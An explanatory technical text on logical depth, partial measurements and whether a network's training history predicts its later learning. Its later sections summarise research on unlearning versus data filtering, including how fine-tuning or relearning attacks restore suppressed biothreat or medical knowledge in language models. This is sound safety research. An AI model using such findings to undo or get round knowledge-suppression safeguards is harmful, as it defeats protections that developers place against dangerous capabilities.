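A third string of a million bits is the final state of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. The row starts in a simple pattern, and a simple rule updates every cell a trillion times. The final row may look as random as the coin flips, but a program of a few hundred bits can print it, because the program needs only the rule, the starting pattern and the number of updates. This program makes 10¹⁸ cell updates. A much faster program could contain the final row and print it directly, but it would be about a million bits long.

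Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, defined logical depth in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988) to capture this difference. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Depth*, state it in a simpler form:

depthₛ(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and has fewer than K(x) + s bits

The number s is the significance level. It sets how much longer than the shortest program a faster one may be and still count.

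| String of a million bits | Short description | Its running time | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A few hundred bits | About a million steps | Low |
| Coin flips | About a million bits | About a million steps | Low |
| Row after a trillion updates | A few hundred bits | About 10¹⁸ steps | Up to about 10¹⁸ steps, if there is no shortcut |

In *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett explains the significance level in terms of hypotheses about an object's origin. If x is deep, any hypothesis that it arose faster contains at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions. For the third string, the fast program has nearly a million bits built in as assumptions, which the slow program computes from the rule.

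Small changes in the significance level s can cause large changes in depth, as Antunes, Souto and Teixeira prove in *Robustness of Logical Depth*. For example, suppose the shortest program for a string has 500 bits and takes 10¹⁸ steps, while another has 600 bits and takes a million. The string's depth is then 10¹⁸ steps at s = 100 and a million at s = 101.

Bennett also proved a slow growth law, which states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with small probability. For the deterministic case, suppose a short, fast program converts x into y, and y is deep. Any fast program for x, followed by the conversion, is a fast program for y, so the combined program must contain about s bits of ad hoc assumptions. The conversion is too short to hold many of them, so nearly all are in the program for x, and x must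 already have been deep. Copying a model or fine-tuning it briefly on simple data therefore adds little depth to its weights.

### Computational depth

Logical depth is a number of steps. Antunes and colleagues propose a related measure in bits. They write Kᵗ(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x within a time limit t, and define the basic computational depth as

Kᵗ(x) − K(x)

For the zeros, both terms are a few hundred bits or less, and for the coin flips both are about a million, so the depth is close to zero for both. For the row of cells, K is a few hundred bits. If there is no shortcut, Kᵗ with a limit of 10¹² steps is about a million bits, so the depth is nearly a million bits. The depth falls to about zero once the limit is high enough to run all the updates.

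Deep strings exist. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹,⁹⁹⁹ programs of at most 999,998 bits, so more than half of all million-bit strings have no program of that length that prints them within 2¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ steps. If we list these strings in order and keep the first 2¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰, we can describe each one by its 100,000-bit position in the list plus a short program that builds the list by brute force. Their computational depth is therefore about 900,000 bits. Bennett gives a similar construction and remarks that nobody could physically carry it out, so this kind of construction doesn't show whether objects people make are deep.

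*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2009) derives a quantitative relation between logical and computational depth. The slow growth law is less firmly established for computational depth than for logical depth. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that no efficient process can increase computational depth under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, and that any proof of this needs some such assumption.

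### Weights as stored computation

If the arithmetic is repeatable, the code, data and random seeds of a training run, together with a record of every intervention by the engineers, are a description of its final weights. The running time of this description is the training compute.

The model from an earlier section, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, has weights that take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. If the code, settings and seeds take up 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, then for someone who already has the data they are a description of the weights 1,600 times shorter than the weights themselves. At a significance level just above 80 million bits, the depth of the weights relative to the data is at most the training compute, because the shortest program cannot have fewer than zero bits, so this description is at most 80 million bits longer than it.

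The bound applies only relative to the data. At 16 bits per token, the training text takes up 240 trillion bits, nearly 1,900 times as much as the weights. Compression would make the text several times shorter, but it would still be far longer than the weights. If the description had to include the data, a program that printed the weights would be shorter, and it would also be fast. The long training run is therefore not evidence that the weights are deep in the absolute sense.

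The data may themselves be deep. Bennett counts a fossil as deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution, and the same is presumably true of much human writing. Depth relative to the data counts only the computation that the training run added.

The weights' computational depth relative to the data, measured in bits, could be almost as large as the file. An observer with the data and a time limit of one day might find no description shorter than the 128 billion bits themselves, because a day is too short to repeat the computation that produced the weights. With the same data and no time limit, 80 million bits would be enough.

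### Why nobody has a lower bound

An upper bound on depth requires only one program that works. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), explains that a lower bound is harder to prove because one must show that no equally simple cause could have produced the same object more quickly. For weights, this means showing that no short program can produce exactly the same weights from the data in less time than training took.

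An object can have a long history and still be shallow. Bennett's example is an old rock whose isotopes show its age. Its depth is small if a computer can simulate its uneventful history quickly. A training run with the learning rate set to zero would also use as much computation as any other, but it would end with its initial random weights, which a computer can regenerate from the seed in seconds. In a real run, many updates may partly cancel one another, and nobody knows how much of the work a cleverer program could skip. An object that seems deep may turn out to be shallow. Bennett suggested that the second million digits of π might be deep, though he noted that this was unproven, and modern formulas produce them in seconds on an ordinary computer.

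How much computation separates weights from their history also depends on whether one counts total computation or parallel steps. *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics* (Machta, 2005) defines the depth of a physical system as the number of parallel computing steps needed to simulate it. Adding up a million gradients in parallel takes little more depth than adding up a few, but a million successive updates take far more, because each starts from the weights the last one left. Two runs with the same total compute can therefore have very different upper bounds on depth, and the bound is smaller for the run with fewer, larger batches.

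No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth. A string that looks random might be the output of a short program that runs for a very long time, and no method can tell in general whether a program will ever stop. With a time limit t, one could in principle find Kᵗ by trying every program, but there are more than 2⁸⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ programs of up to 80 million bits.

### Depth is not the cost of recovering the past

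Logical depth measures the computation needed to produce an object from a short description, not the difficulty of working back from a network's weights to their history. In a blog post on logical depth and neural networks, Jukic suggests that fully interpreting a network would take at least as much compute as training it, because there is "no way of cheating logical depth". He presents this as a bold claim and his use of the theory as a loose mental model. The conclusion does not follow from the definition of depth, because someone who interprets a network already has the weights.

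An object's depth and the computation needed to recover its history can differ in either direction. If the program for the row of cells also writes the rule and the starting pattern at the end of its output, the output is as deep as before, but anyone can read its history in seconds. Conversely, a computer can multiply two secret random thousand-digit primes in a fraction of a second. The product is shallow, because no program that produces it is much shorter than one that simply prints it, yet nobody knows a practical way to recover the two primes from it. If training has erased a fact, as in the run that read three random bits, no amount of computation can recover it from the final state.

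*Complexity as Thermodynamic Depth* (Lloyd and Pagels, 1988) proposes a measure of complexity that is closer to the question about the past. Thermodynamic depth is the amount of information needed to identify the path that led to a state, given the state, or Ent(H | S) in the earlier notation. In the XOR example it is one bit after two training bits and two bits after three. Because it ignores computation, it measures what even an observer with unlimited computation cannot recover. Bennett notes that an old rock can have a large thermodynamic depth, reflecting everything that happened to it, and a small logical depth.

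Crutchfield and Shalizi, in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* (1998), object that thermodynamic depth depends on an arbitrary choice of states. Lumping all the states together makes it zero, and dividing one state into n equally likely ones raises it by an amount proportional to log n. They also show that it measures only randomness. A process that jumps at random among three states gains log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of depth at every step, although it builds no structure.

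The first objection applies to training. Suppose a run reads 100 batches in random order, and its final weights contain no information about the order. If the history includes the order, the thermodynamic depth is log₂ 100!, about 525 bits. If the history is only the set of batches, the depth is zero. So we have to specify which facts about the past matter before we can measure how much of the past is missing from the weights.

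### What a checkpoint saves

Depth helps explain the value of checkpoints. Given the code, data and seeds, a step number is enough to identify any checkpoint, and it takes about 20 bits in a run of a million steps. The checkpoint itself therefore adds nothing for an observer with unlimited computation, and its value to anyone else is the computation it saves.

Repeating a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a cluster that performs 10¹⁸ per second takes 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 231 days. If the developer saved the complete training state at 1,000 evenly spaced points, replaying one segment takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. The table assumes 840 GB per checkpoint, the figure given earlier for a model with 70 billion weights and Adam's averages.

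| Saved states | Time to replay one segment | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the start | 231 days | Under 1 TB |
| 10 | 23 days | 8.4 TB |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 84 TB |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 840 TB |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 8,400 TB |

Suppose an investigator wants to find the batches that gave a model a bad habit. If the habit appeared once and then stayed, testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of the run it began in, and repeating this about ten times narrows the search to one segment in 1,000. With the data and code for that segment, the investigator can replay it in 5.6 hours. Without checkpoints, the replay has to start from the beginning, which takes most of the 231 days if the habit appeared late.

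Checkpoints would also let an investigator with 1,000 such clusters replay all the segments at once and check the whole run in 5.6 hours, although the total number of operations would be the same. With only the starting state, the extra clusters would help much less, because each segment starts from the final state of the one before.

Someone with only the final weights can do none of this, and cannot run the updates backwards either, because different histories can lead to the same weights.

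### When the data contain the answer and the weights reveal it

The weights sometimes help even an observer who already has the data. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies one such case, sparse parity. Each example is a string of n random bits, and its label is the XOR of k of them, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones and 0 otherwise. The k positions are the same in every example, and the task is to find them.

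With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten bits. Each label rules out about half of the wrong sets, so around 100 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But a guess with nine of the ten bits right predicts the labels no better than chance, so a search gets no sign that it is close. Trying every set at a million per second would take about eight billion years.

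If the labels contain no errors, the problem can be solved quickly, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can solve a thousand such equations in about a second. This method fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe the noisy problem takes a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. For the harder version, in which the number of hidden bits grows with n, *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) still cites a 2003 algorithm as the fastest known, with a running time of 2 to a power proportional to n/log n.

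Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small network on problems with up to 30 bits, of which up to four were hidden. In almost every setting, with some learning rate, at least a fifth of the 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The error stayed close to 50% for most of training, then fell quickly. The weights were moving towards the hidden bits all along, although this was not visible in the loss.

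Once such a network is perfect, anyone can find the hidden bits without the data by running it on one input and then again with each bit flipped in turn. The output changes only when the flipped bit is one of the hidden ones, so 31 runs are enough for 30 bits. Training has already done the search, and the weights store the result. This saves very little computation in these experiments, since a computer can check all 27,405 sets of four bits out of 30 almost instantly. On the problem with 1,000 bits, the network would presumably fail to learn, and the hidden bits could not be found from its weights.

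Later work has clarified how much computation the search takes. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a 2024 result by Kou and others that a variant of gradient descent using only the sign of each gradient needs a number of steps proportional to log n. Each step uses a batch of roughly nᵏ⁻¹ examples, however, so most of the computation is in the batches. This number of examples matches a known lower bound for learners that use only approximate averages over the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that ordinary small-batch training uses individual examples, so applying the bound to it requires a further proof that such averages could reproduce its path.

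Different training data can greatly reduce the computation the search needs. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), the training examples include the intermediate steps of the XOR calculation, which reveal the hidden bits one at a time. A simplified one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, provably learns the task from these examples. Training then gradually removes the steps until the network gives the answer immediately. The network ends up with the behaviour that direct training is meant to produce, so its behaviour alone does not show whether the search took a lot of computation.

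More data of the same kind does not always help a learner with limited computation. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and simpler layered networks on parity problems in which about half of the bits mattered. With a fixed number of training steps, transformers were sometimes less accurate when trained on more distinct examples. Their accuracy on the training examples was also low, so they were learning more slowly rather than memorising. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the number of steps grew with the dataset. The simpler networks improved steadily with more data.

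## Why partial measurements bring the past back in

The proof that the past is redundant does not apply to an observer who has only a test score, a loss value or a probe result. These measurements omit things that affect the network's future and that its training history may reveal.

### When a coarser description is enough

Suppose we sort the states of a Markov process into groups and record only the group at each step. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that this typically destroys the Markov property, so earlier groups help predict the next one. If the groups still form a Markov process, mathematicians call the original process lumpable for that grouping.

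John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition for this in a textbook on Markov chains, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates it. For any two groups A and B, every state in A must have the same probability of moving into B at the next step:

P(next state in B | x) = P(next state in B | x′), for all states x and x′ in A

The past could help only by narrowing down which state in A the process is in. If the chance of moving to each group is the same from every state in A, knowing the state doesn't help predict the next group.

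Kemeny and Snell's standard example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where tomorrow depends only on today:

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A forecaster in Oz who records only "nice" or "bad" can ignore everything before today, because rain and snow are each followed by nice weather with probability 1/4. A forecaster who records only "snow" or "no snow" can't tell rain from nice weather, and snow follows rain with probability 1/4 but nice weather with probability 1/2. Yesterday's record then helps predict tomorrow, because it affects which of the two today is likely to be. If it snowed yesterday but not today, today is equally likely to be rainy or nice, and the chance of snow tomorrow is 3/8. If it snowed on neither day, today is more likely to be rainy, since Oz never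 has two nice days in a row, and in the long run the chance of snow tomorrow is 5/16.

The same condition can be written with entropies, as *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) does. Let X be the exact state and Y its group. In the long run, the process is lumpable exactly when

Ent(Y₂ | Y₁) − Ent(Y₂ | X₁) = 0

This means the exact state predicts the next group no better than the present group does. The paper describes such cases as rare, and for some processes the only groupings that work are the trivial ones, which merge all the states or none.

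### A hidden bit

A machine contains a bit that never changes and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each test of the machine reads 1 with probability 0.9 if the bit is 1 and 0.1 if the bit is 0.

Suppose the first two readings are 1 and 1. If the bit is 1, this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and if it is 0, with probability 0.01. The bit is therefore 1 with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, and the next reading is 1 with probability

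0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.89

Now suppose the readings are 0 and then 1. Either value of the bit would give this result with probability 0.09, so the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the next reading is 1 with probability 0.50. The latest reading is the same in both cases, but the predictions differ because the earlier readings differ. Somebody who opens the machine and finds that the bit is 1 predicts that the next reading will be 1 with probability 0.9, regardless of the earlier readings.

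The complete state is the bit and the latest reading. Recording only the reading merges two states, one followed by another 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, which violates Kemeny and Snell's condition.

The order of the readings makes no difference. If the record contains d more 1s than 0s, the odds that the bit is 1 are 9ᵈ to 1:

| Readings so far | d | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
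|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

No fixed number of recent readings is enough for the best prediction. If the last ten contain five 1s and five 0s, they cancel out, and the prediction depends entirely on the readings before them. With two earlier readings, the probability that the next reading is 1 is 0.89 if both were 1, and 0.11 if both were 0.

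### Making up for the missing part of the state

An observer who can measure only part of a system's state can use past measurements in place of the missing part. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism does this by rewriting the system's equations so that they contain only the observed variables. *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* illustrates the idea with billiard balls. Suppose we follow only three of the balls on a table. One of them hits a ball we are not following, which later hits another of our three. This second ball changes course for no visible reason, and we can predict the change only if we remember the earlier collision.

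*Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2018) derives the equations for a simple case with one visible variable x and one hidden variable y. In slightly simplified notation, they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = a·x + b·y

dy/dt = c·x − k·y

Solving the equation for y and inserting the result into the equation for x gives

dx/dt = a·x(t) + b·c·∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) x(s) ds + b·e^(−kt) y(0)

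Only the hidden variable's starting value, y(0), remains. The integral that replaces the rest, called the memory term, sums all past values of x with coefficients that decay at the rate k. An optimizer's momentum has this form for someone who sees only the network's weights, because it is a decaying sum of past gradients. The formalism treats the y(0) term as noise, although y(0) is unknown rather than random.

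In these terms, the hidden bit is a case where c and k are both zero, because the readings do not affect the bit and the bit does not fade. The memory term vanishes, but y(0) remains as an unknown constant, and the earlier readings are evidence of its value.

*Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) stresses that reducing a large system to a few variables necessarily introduces a memory term. Its simulations needed this term for accuracy, even where the term was very small.

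Delay embedding is simpler, because it just adds earlier readings to the present one. A single photograph of a pendulum shows its position but not which way it is swinging, while two photographs in quick succession show both. In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved a general result for smooth deterministic systems. If the states that a system visits form a set with n dimensions, then 2n + 1 successive readings of almost any one quantity are enough to identify the state:

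(zₜ, zₜ₋₁, …, zₜ₋₂ₙ)

The theorem does not cover noisy readings, which is why no fixed window works for the hidden bit. It would also require 14 billion readings if a run could vary all of a network's 7 billion weights independently.

The field of computational mechanics starts from the whole past and discards whatever does not affect predictions. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for the future:

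P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal states predict as well as the whole past, that no smaller summary does so, and that this smallest summary is unique. *Causal blankets* (2020) explains that the causal states also form a Markov process, so describing the original process by its causal states restores the Markov property. After a finite number of readings from the machine, the causal state is the number d, and an observer can forget the rest of the record, including its length.

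The name "causal states" is misleading when part of the system is hidden. *Causal blankets* points out that these states are then only the best available predictors and need not correspond to causes. The number d summarises the observer's evidence and is not part of the machine. The bit itself predicts better than any summary of the readings, because it is not a function of them.

### Networks with the same output and different futures

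A score, loss value or probe reading groups together all networks that share it, such as those that answer 71% of a test correctly. Under Kemeny and Snell's condition, the past is irrelevant for predicting later scores only if all networks with the same score have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other scores.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, show how this fails in a network with only two weights, a and w, whose output is a × w. Training should bring the output to 2. Network A has weights 1 and 1, and network B has weights 2 and 1/2, so both output 1 and have the same error. Under gradient training in very small steps, the output changes at the speed

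(2 − output) × (a² + w²)

The output of A therefore starts to rise at a speed of 2 and that of B at 4.25. The output and a² + w² together determine how training will continue, but the output alone does not. An observer who sees only outputs could calculate a² + w² from two readings in quick succession (a delay embedding), by dividing the speed of the change by the remaining distance to 2.

The difference remains after training. One can calculate from their equations that when both networks output 2, a² + w² is 4 for A and about 5.5 for B. Both now have a perfect score, but B would still adapt faster to a new target.

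Wang and colleagues prove more generally, for small-step training on all the data at once, that a set of outputs is enough to predict its own later course, whatever the target, only if all networks with those outputs would respond to training in the same way. Adding a few more measurements is sometimes enough. In a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters, 15 averages over the parameters reproduced the outputs on three training inputs almost exactly. This works only as long as no neuron switches on or off for any of these inputs. Reproducing the outputs of such a network on every possible input generally takes at least 480 numbers, two thirds as many as there are parameters.

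For larger networks, the evidence comes from experiments. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) compares thirteen training runs of a small language model at points where they had similar loss, accuracy or step counts. None of these quantities was enough to predict which capabilities the model would later gain or lose. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), classifiers with different training histories were given the same further training. Their accuracy became similar, but after 50,000 updates the signals in their deeper layers still differed according to their history. This result shows that accuracy does not reflect all traces of the past, but it does not show that these traces affect later learning.

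A loss curve contains more information than its latest value. Experiments are needed to tell whether it also contains more than a careful measurement of the present network, but Hofmann and Mäder note that researchers who extrapolate loss curves rarely make that comparison.

### Forgotten or never learned

Developers who want a model to lack knowledge of a dangerous subject can filter texts about it out of the training data, or they can train on everything and suppress the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. Both models may then fail the same test on the subject. But if someone later fine-tunes them on texts about it, the unlearned model often regains the knowledge much faster than the filtered one learns it.

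In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on the unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes texts on the unwanted subject.

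They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the subject. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that didn't list the options. The filtered and circuit-broken models did about equally badly overall. The circuit-broken models scored slightly lower on multiple choice. Without options, the filtered models scored slightly lower, no better than chance.

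O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on texts about the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The Wikipedia text did not teach the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights of the circuit-broken model.

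Another test can separate the two kinds of model without fine-tuning. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it and did well, but circuit breaking made models fail even then. The closed-book score had not distinguished a model that lacked the answers from one that could not use them.

Circuit breaking and filtering produce models that differ in many ways, so the difference in relearning might disappear if the models' behaviour matched more closely. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the oracle, on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was almost zero. They did the same with a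 randomly initialised network.

All three models now behaved almost identically on English and Korean text. When trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle at every learning rate tested. The network that started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. An arithmetic experiment, in which the models were meant to forget multiplication and division, showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence that, at least at this scale, training history helps predict future learning even when output behaviour is known.

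In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tried to make an image classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes from its training data. They applied various unlearning methods and compared the results with a classifier retrained without those pictures. The unlearned and retrained classifiers all classified about half of the 500 pictures correctly. The researchers then fine-tuned them only on the pictures they had not tried to remove. Accuracy on the 500 airplanes rose to nearly 100% for several of the unlearning methods but stayed at about 50% for the retrained classifier. This difference did not appear with typical airplanes, because the retrained classifier recognised them anyway.

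The methods that left the weights closest to the original model's were the easiest to undo. Measuring that distance requires no fine-tuning, but it does require a copy of the original weights. An earlier checkpoint therefore helps predict how a model with a given score will relearn.

### What relearning speed leaves out

Relearning speed is a finer measurement than a test score, but still a partial one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models of up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They report that filtering the training data was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Slow relearning alone does not show that a model never learned the subject.

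Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) found a training history that slows the learning of medical text much more than filtering alone does. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary steps, took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. The table shows results for models with about a billion weights. The medical loss is measured on the correct answers to medical questions and compared with an unfiltered model's. The last column is the amount of medical text needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles.

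| Treatment of medical text | Rise in medical loss before fine-tuning | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering out individual tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering out documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before fine-tuning, the model that went through unlearning after training seemed to have the least knowledge, but it needed only a fourteenth as much text to recover as the model with suppression during training. Even the suppressed model recovered after fine-tuning on only about 0.01% as many tokens as the roughly 20 billion it had trained on. These token counts are not comparable with the hundreds of millions in *Deep Ignorance*, because the recovery point here was defined by the performance of a small model on one kind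 of text.

Image models that have unlearned data can also relearn it less readily than models retrained without it. In *UNO* (2025), a test of image generators, unlearned models trained on handwritten digits produced the forgotten digit less often after a relearning attack than a model retrained without it, but for pictures of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports a similar result to the one for digits, in classifiers of small photographs. One attack raised a retrained classifier's accuracy on a class it had never seen from 0% to about 66%. The same attack raised accuracy from 1% to 24% for a classifier that had unlearned the class with a method called SCRUB. A classifier that already distinguishes nine kinds of object may need very little to recognise a tenth, so quick learning does not prove earlier exposure.

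*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned language models recovered more of the forgotten content after fine-tuning on sentences with a similar grammatical form than after fine-tuning on texts on the same topic. Testing only with texts on the topic would underestimate how much a model could recover.

### Information never read and information that is too hard to use

For an observer who has the weights but cannot find the secret password, the log adds only usable information. For one who has only a partial measurement, the history can add ordinary mutual information too. Let M be a measurement of the complete state S, such as a test score, and let H be the history and F the future, as before. Then it is possible that

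I(H; F | M) > 0, although I(H; F | S) = 0

Unlimited computation would not bring the first quantity down to zero.

If Lee and colleagues had matched the formerly bilingual model to the oracle on every possible input, an observer who could only send questions to the two models would get the same answers from both and could never find out which would learn Korean faster. Someone with both sets of weights could find out with little computation, by training a copy of each model for 500 steps. By contrast, enough questions would reveal the password, while having the weights may not help in practice.

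A tester who has the weights can face both problems. They can check whether a model quickly relearns a given subject, but they may not know which subject the developer tried to remove, and trying thousands of subjects would take thousands of fine-tuning runs. A list of the suppressed documents would save the tester computation, even though the weights already determine how fast the model would relearn each one.

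## Experiments on whether recorded history improves predictions

Someone who knows only a model's test score can often make better predictions by also learning its training history. Few researchers have tested whether the history still helps someone who has carefully measured the present network, and they have tested only small networks.

### Forecasting the end of a run

Engineers often try hundreds of settings and would like to stop unpromising runs early. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers for 15 epochs each to test how well a run's log predicts its outcome. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and two other settings, and logged the loss, the training accuracy, the growth of the weights, and how consistent the gradients were across batches.

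A statistical model then forecast the final accuracy of new runs from the settings and the log of the first five epochs. Its forecasts accounted for 92% to 99% of the variation between runs (R²), depending on the network and the images. For one common type of network, the forecasts were off by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 26.9 for always guessing the mean.

For the same type of network, R² was already about 0.94 after the first epoch, so the next four log entries added little. Adding the gradient and weight measurements to a log of loss and accuracy raised R² by between 0.005 and 0.060. Naik and colleagues compared logs with different contents, but they did not compare a whole log with its latest entry alone. Their results show that early readings predict the outcome well, but not whether past readings improve predictions made from present ones.

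Hofmann and Mäder compared forecasts based on the whole training log with forecasts based on its latest entry, using 1,560 runs. They chose thirteen families of mathematical functions, such as polynomials and solutions of differential equations, and trained 120 small networks on each family for up to 240 epochs. Several forecasting methods predicted the final test error after 12, 24 and 48 epochs. Each method learned from 1,000 runs on twelve of the families and was tested on runs from the thirteenth. The table shows the average forecast error in the logarithm of the final test error.

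| Forecast based on | After 12 epochs | After 24 epochs | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error, repeated as the forecast | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Fitted model of the latest log entry | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Fitted model of the whole log so far | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

After 12 epochs, the model given the whole log predicted with 30.3% less error than the current validation error did (90% interval 15.8 to 39.4%), and with 13.1% less error than the model given only the latest entry. After 48 epochs, its advantage over the current validation error was 0.8% (interval −19.8 to 15.2%), so the study did not detect a benefit from the history at that point.

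Hofmann and Mäder decided in advance that, at epoch 48, a model with the whole log had to beat the model of the latest entry by at least 10% on average, and in at least nine of the thirteen families. One such model gained 15.1% on average but improved on only eight families. This gain means little, because by epoch 48 the model of the latest entry was doing worse than repeating the current validation error.

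The early benefit also depended on the task being unfamiliar. When the forecasters could learn from runs on all thirteen families, using the whole log gave an error of 0.499 after 12 epochs, compared with 0.464 for the latest entry alone. This is probably because a forecaster trained on many runs of the same kind of task can already interpret a single reading. On an unfamiliar task, the earlier readings at least show how fast the error is falling.

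In a smaller experiment, Hofmann and Mäder found that models using training history predicted final accuracy no better than a simple formula based on the current accuracy and the type of network. They trained 72 image classifiers for 60 epochs and, after six epochs, forecast their final accuracy. The formula was off by an average of 6.7 percentage points, the best of ten history models by 6.8, and a forecast that repeated the current accuracy by 28.7. After 24 epochs, the formula was off by 3.7 points and the history models by 5.0. Most of history's apparent advantage over repeating the current accuracy therefore came from knowing that accuracy usually rises during training, which a forecaster can learn from other runs. Hofmann and Mäder added the formula after their first analysis, and they could not estimate the uncertainty because they had only three groups of test tasks.

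### Forecasting how a network will respond to further training

Hofmann and Mäder's main study looked at how much a network would improve if it trained briefly on something new. They used 42 networks of about 21,000 weights each. Every network trained on twelve short tasks for 100 updates each, then on a final task, the same for all networks, for 400 updates.

Before the final task, 12 of the networks cycled through three tasks, 12 had a new task each time, and 12 alternated between tasks very similar to the final one and tasks almost opposite to it. The other six networks served only to check the measurement.

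At four points during the final task, Hofmann and Mäder copied each network, trained the copy for 100 updates on a new task, and recorded the average fall in its loss. They compared two predictors of this fall. The baseline used 748 measurements of the present network, including its losses, the sizes of its weights and gradients, its outputs on 64 fixed inputs, and the effect of a single trial update. The history predictor also used a summary of the log in at most four numbers. Hofmann and Mäder required in advance that the history predictor reduce the baseline's error by at least 10%.

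Before interpreting the result, they checked that the measurement could detect a known difference between networks. Doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it can leave the network's output unchanged, as in the earlier two-weight networks, where one has weights 1 and 1 and the other has 2 and 1/2. Such networks respond differently to training, so a useful measurement should tell them apart. The first check failed because the effect was too small and one type of response varied too much between repetitions. By their own rules, this meant the hypothesis was neither supported nor rejected. The measurement passed after they rescaled the weights more strongly, used more networks and repeated the noisy measurements. This second check averaged the response over 85 updates instead of 100, so the measurement was not exactly the same.

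The history predictor's error was 21.4% larger than the baseline's, with a 90% interval from 91.9% larger to 8.1% smaller. A more flexible history predictor did about as badly, although it had fitted the training cases better than the baseline, which suggests overfitting. With a simpler summary of the history, the error was 0.9% larger than the baseline's, with an interval from 2.4% larger to 1.3% smaller.

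The upper end of the main interval is below the required 10%, but the test used only six networks, and an interval estimated from so few is rough. A reliable test would take about 200. The baseline was also not very accurate, with a typical error 1.33 times the standard deviation of the responses in the networks used to fit it, so the study compared two poor predictors. Networks with the same kind of history all had the same twelve tasks, so the study covered only three task sequences.

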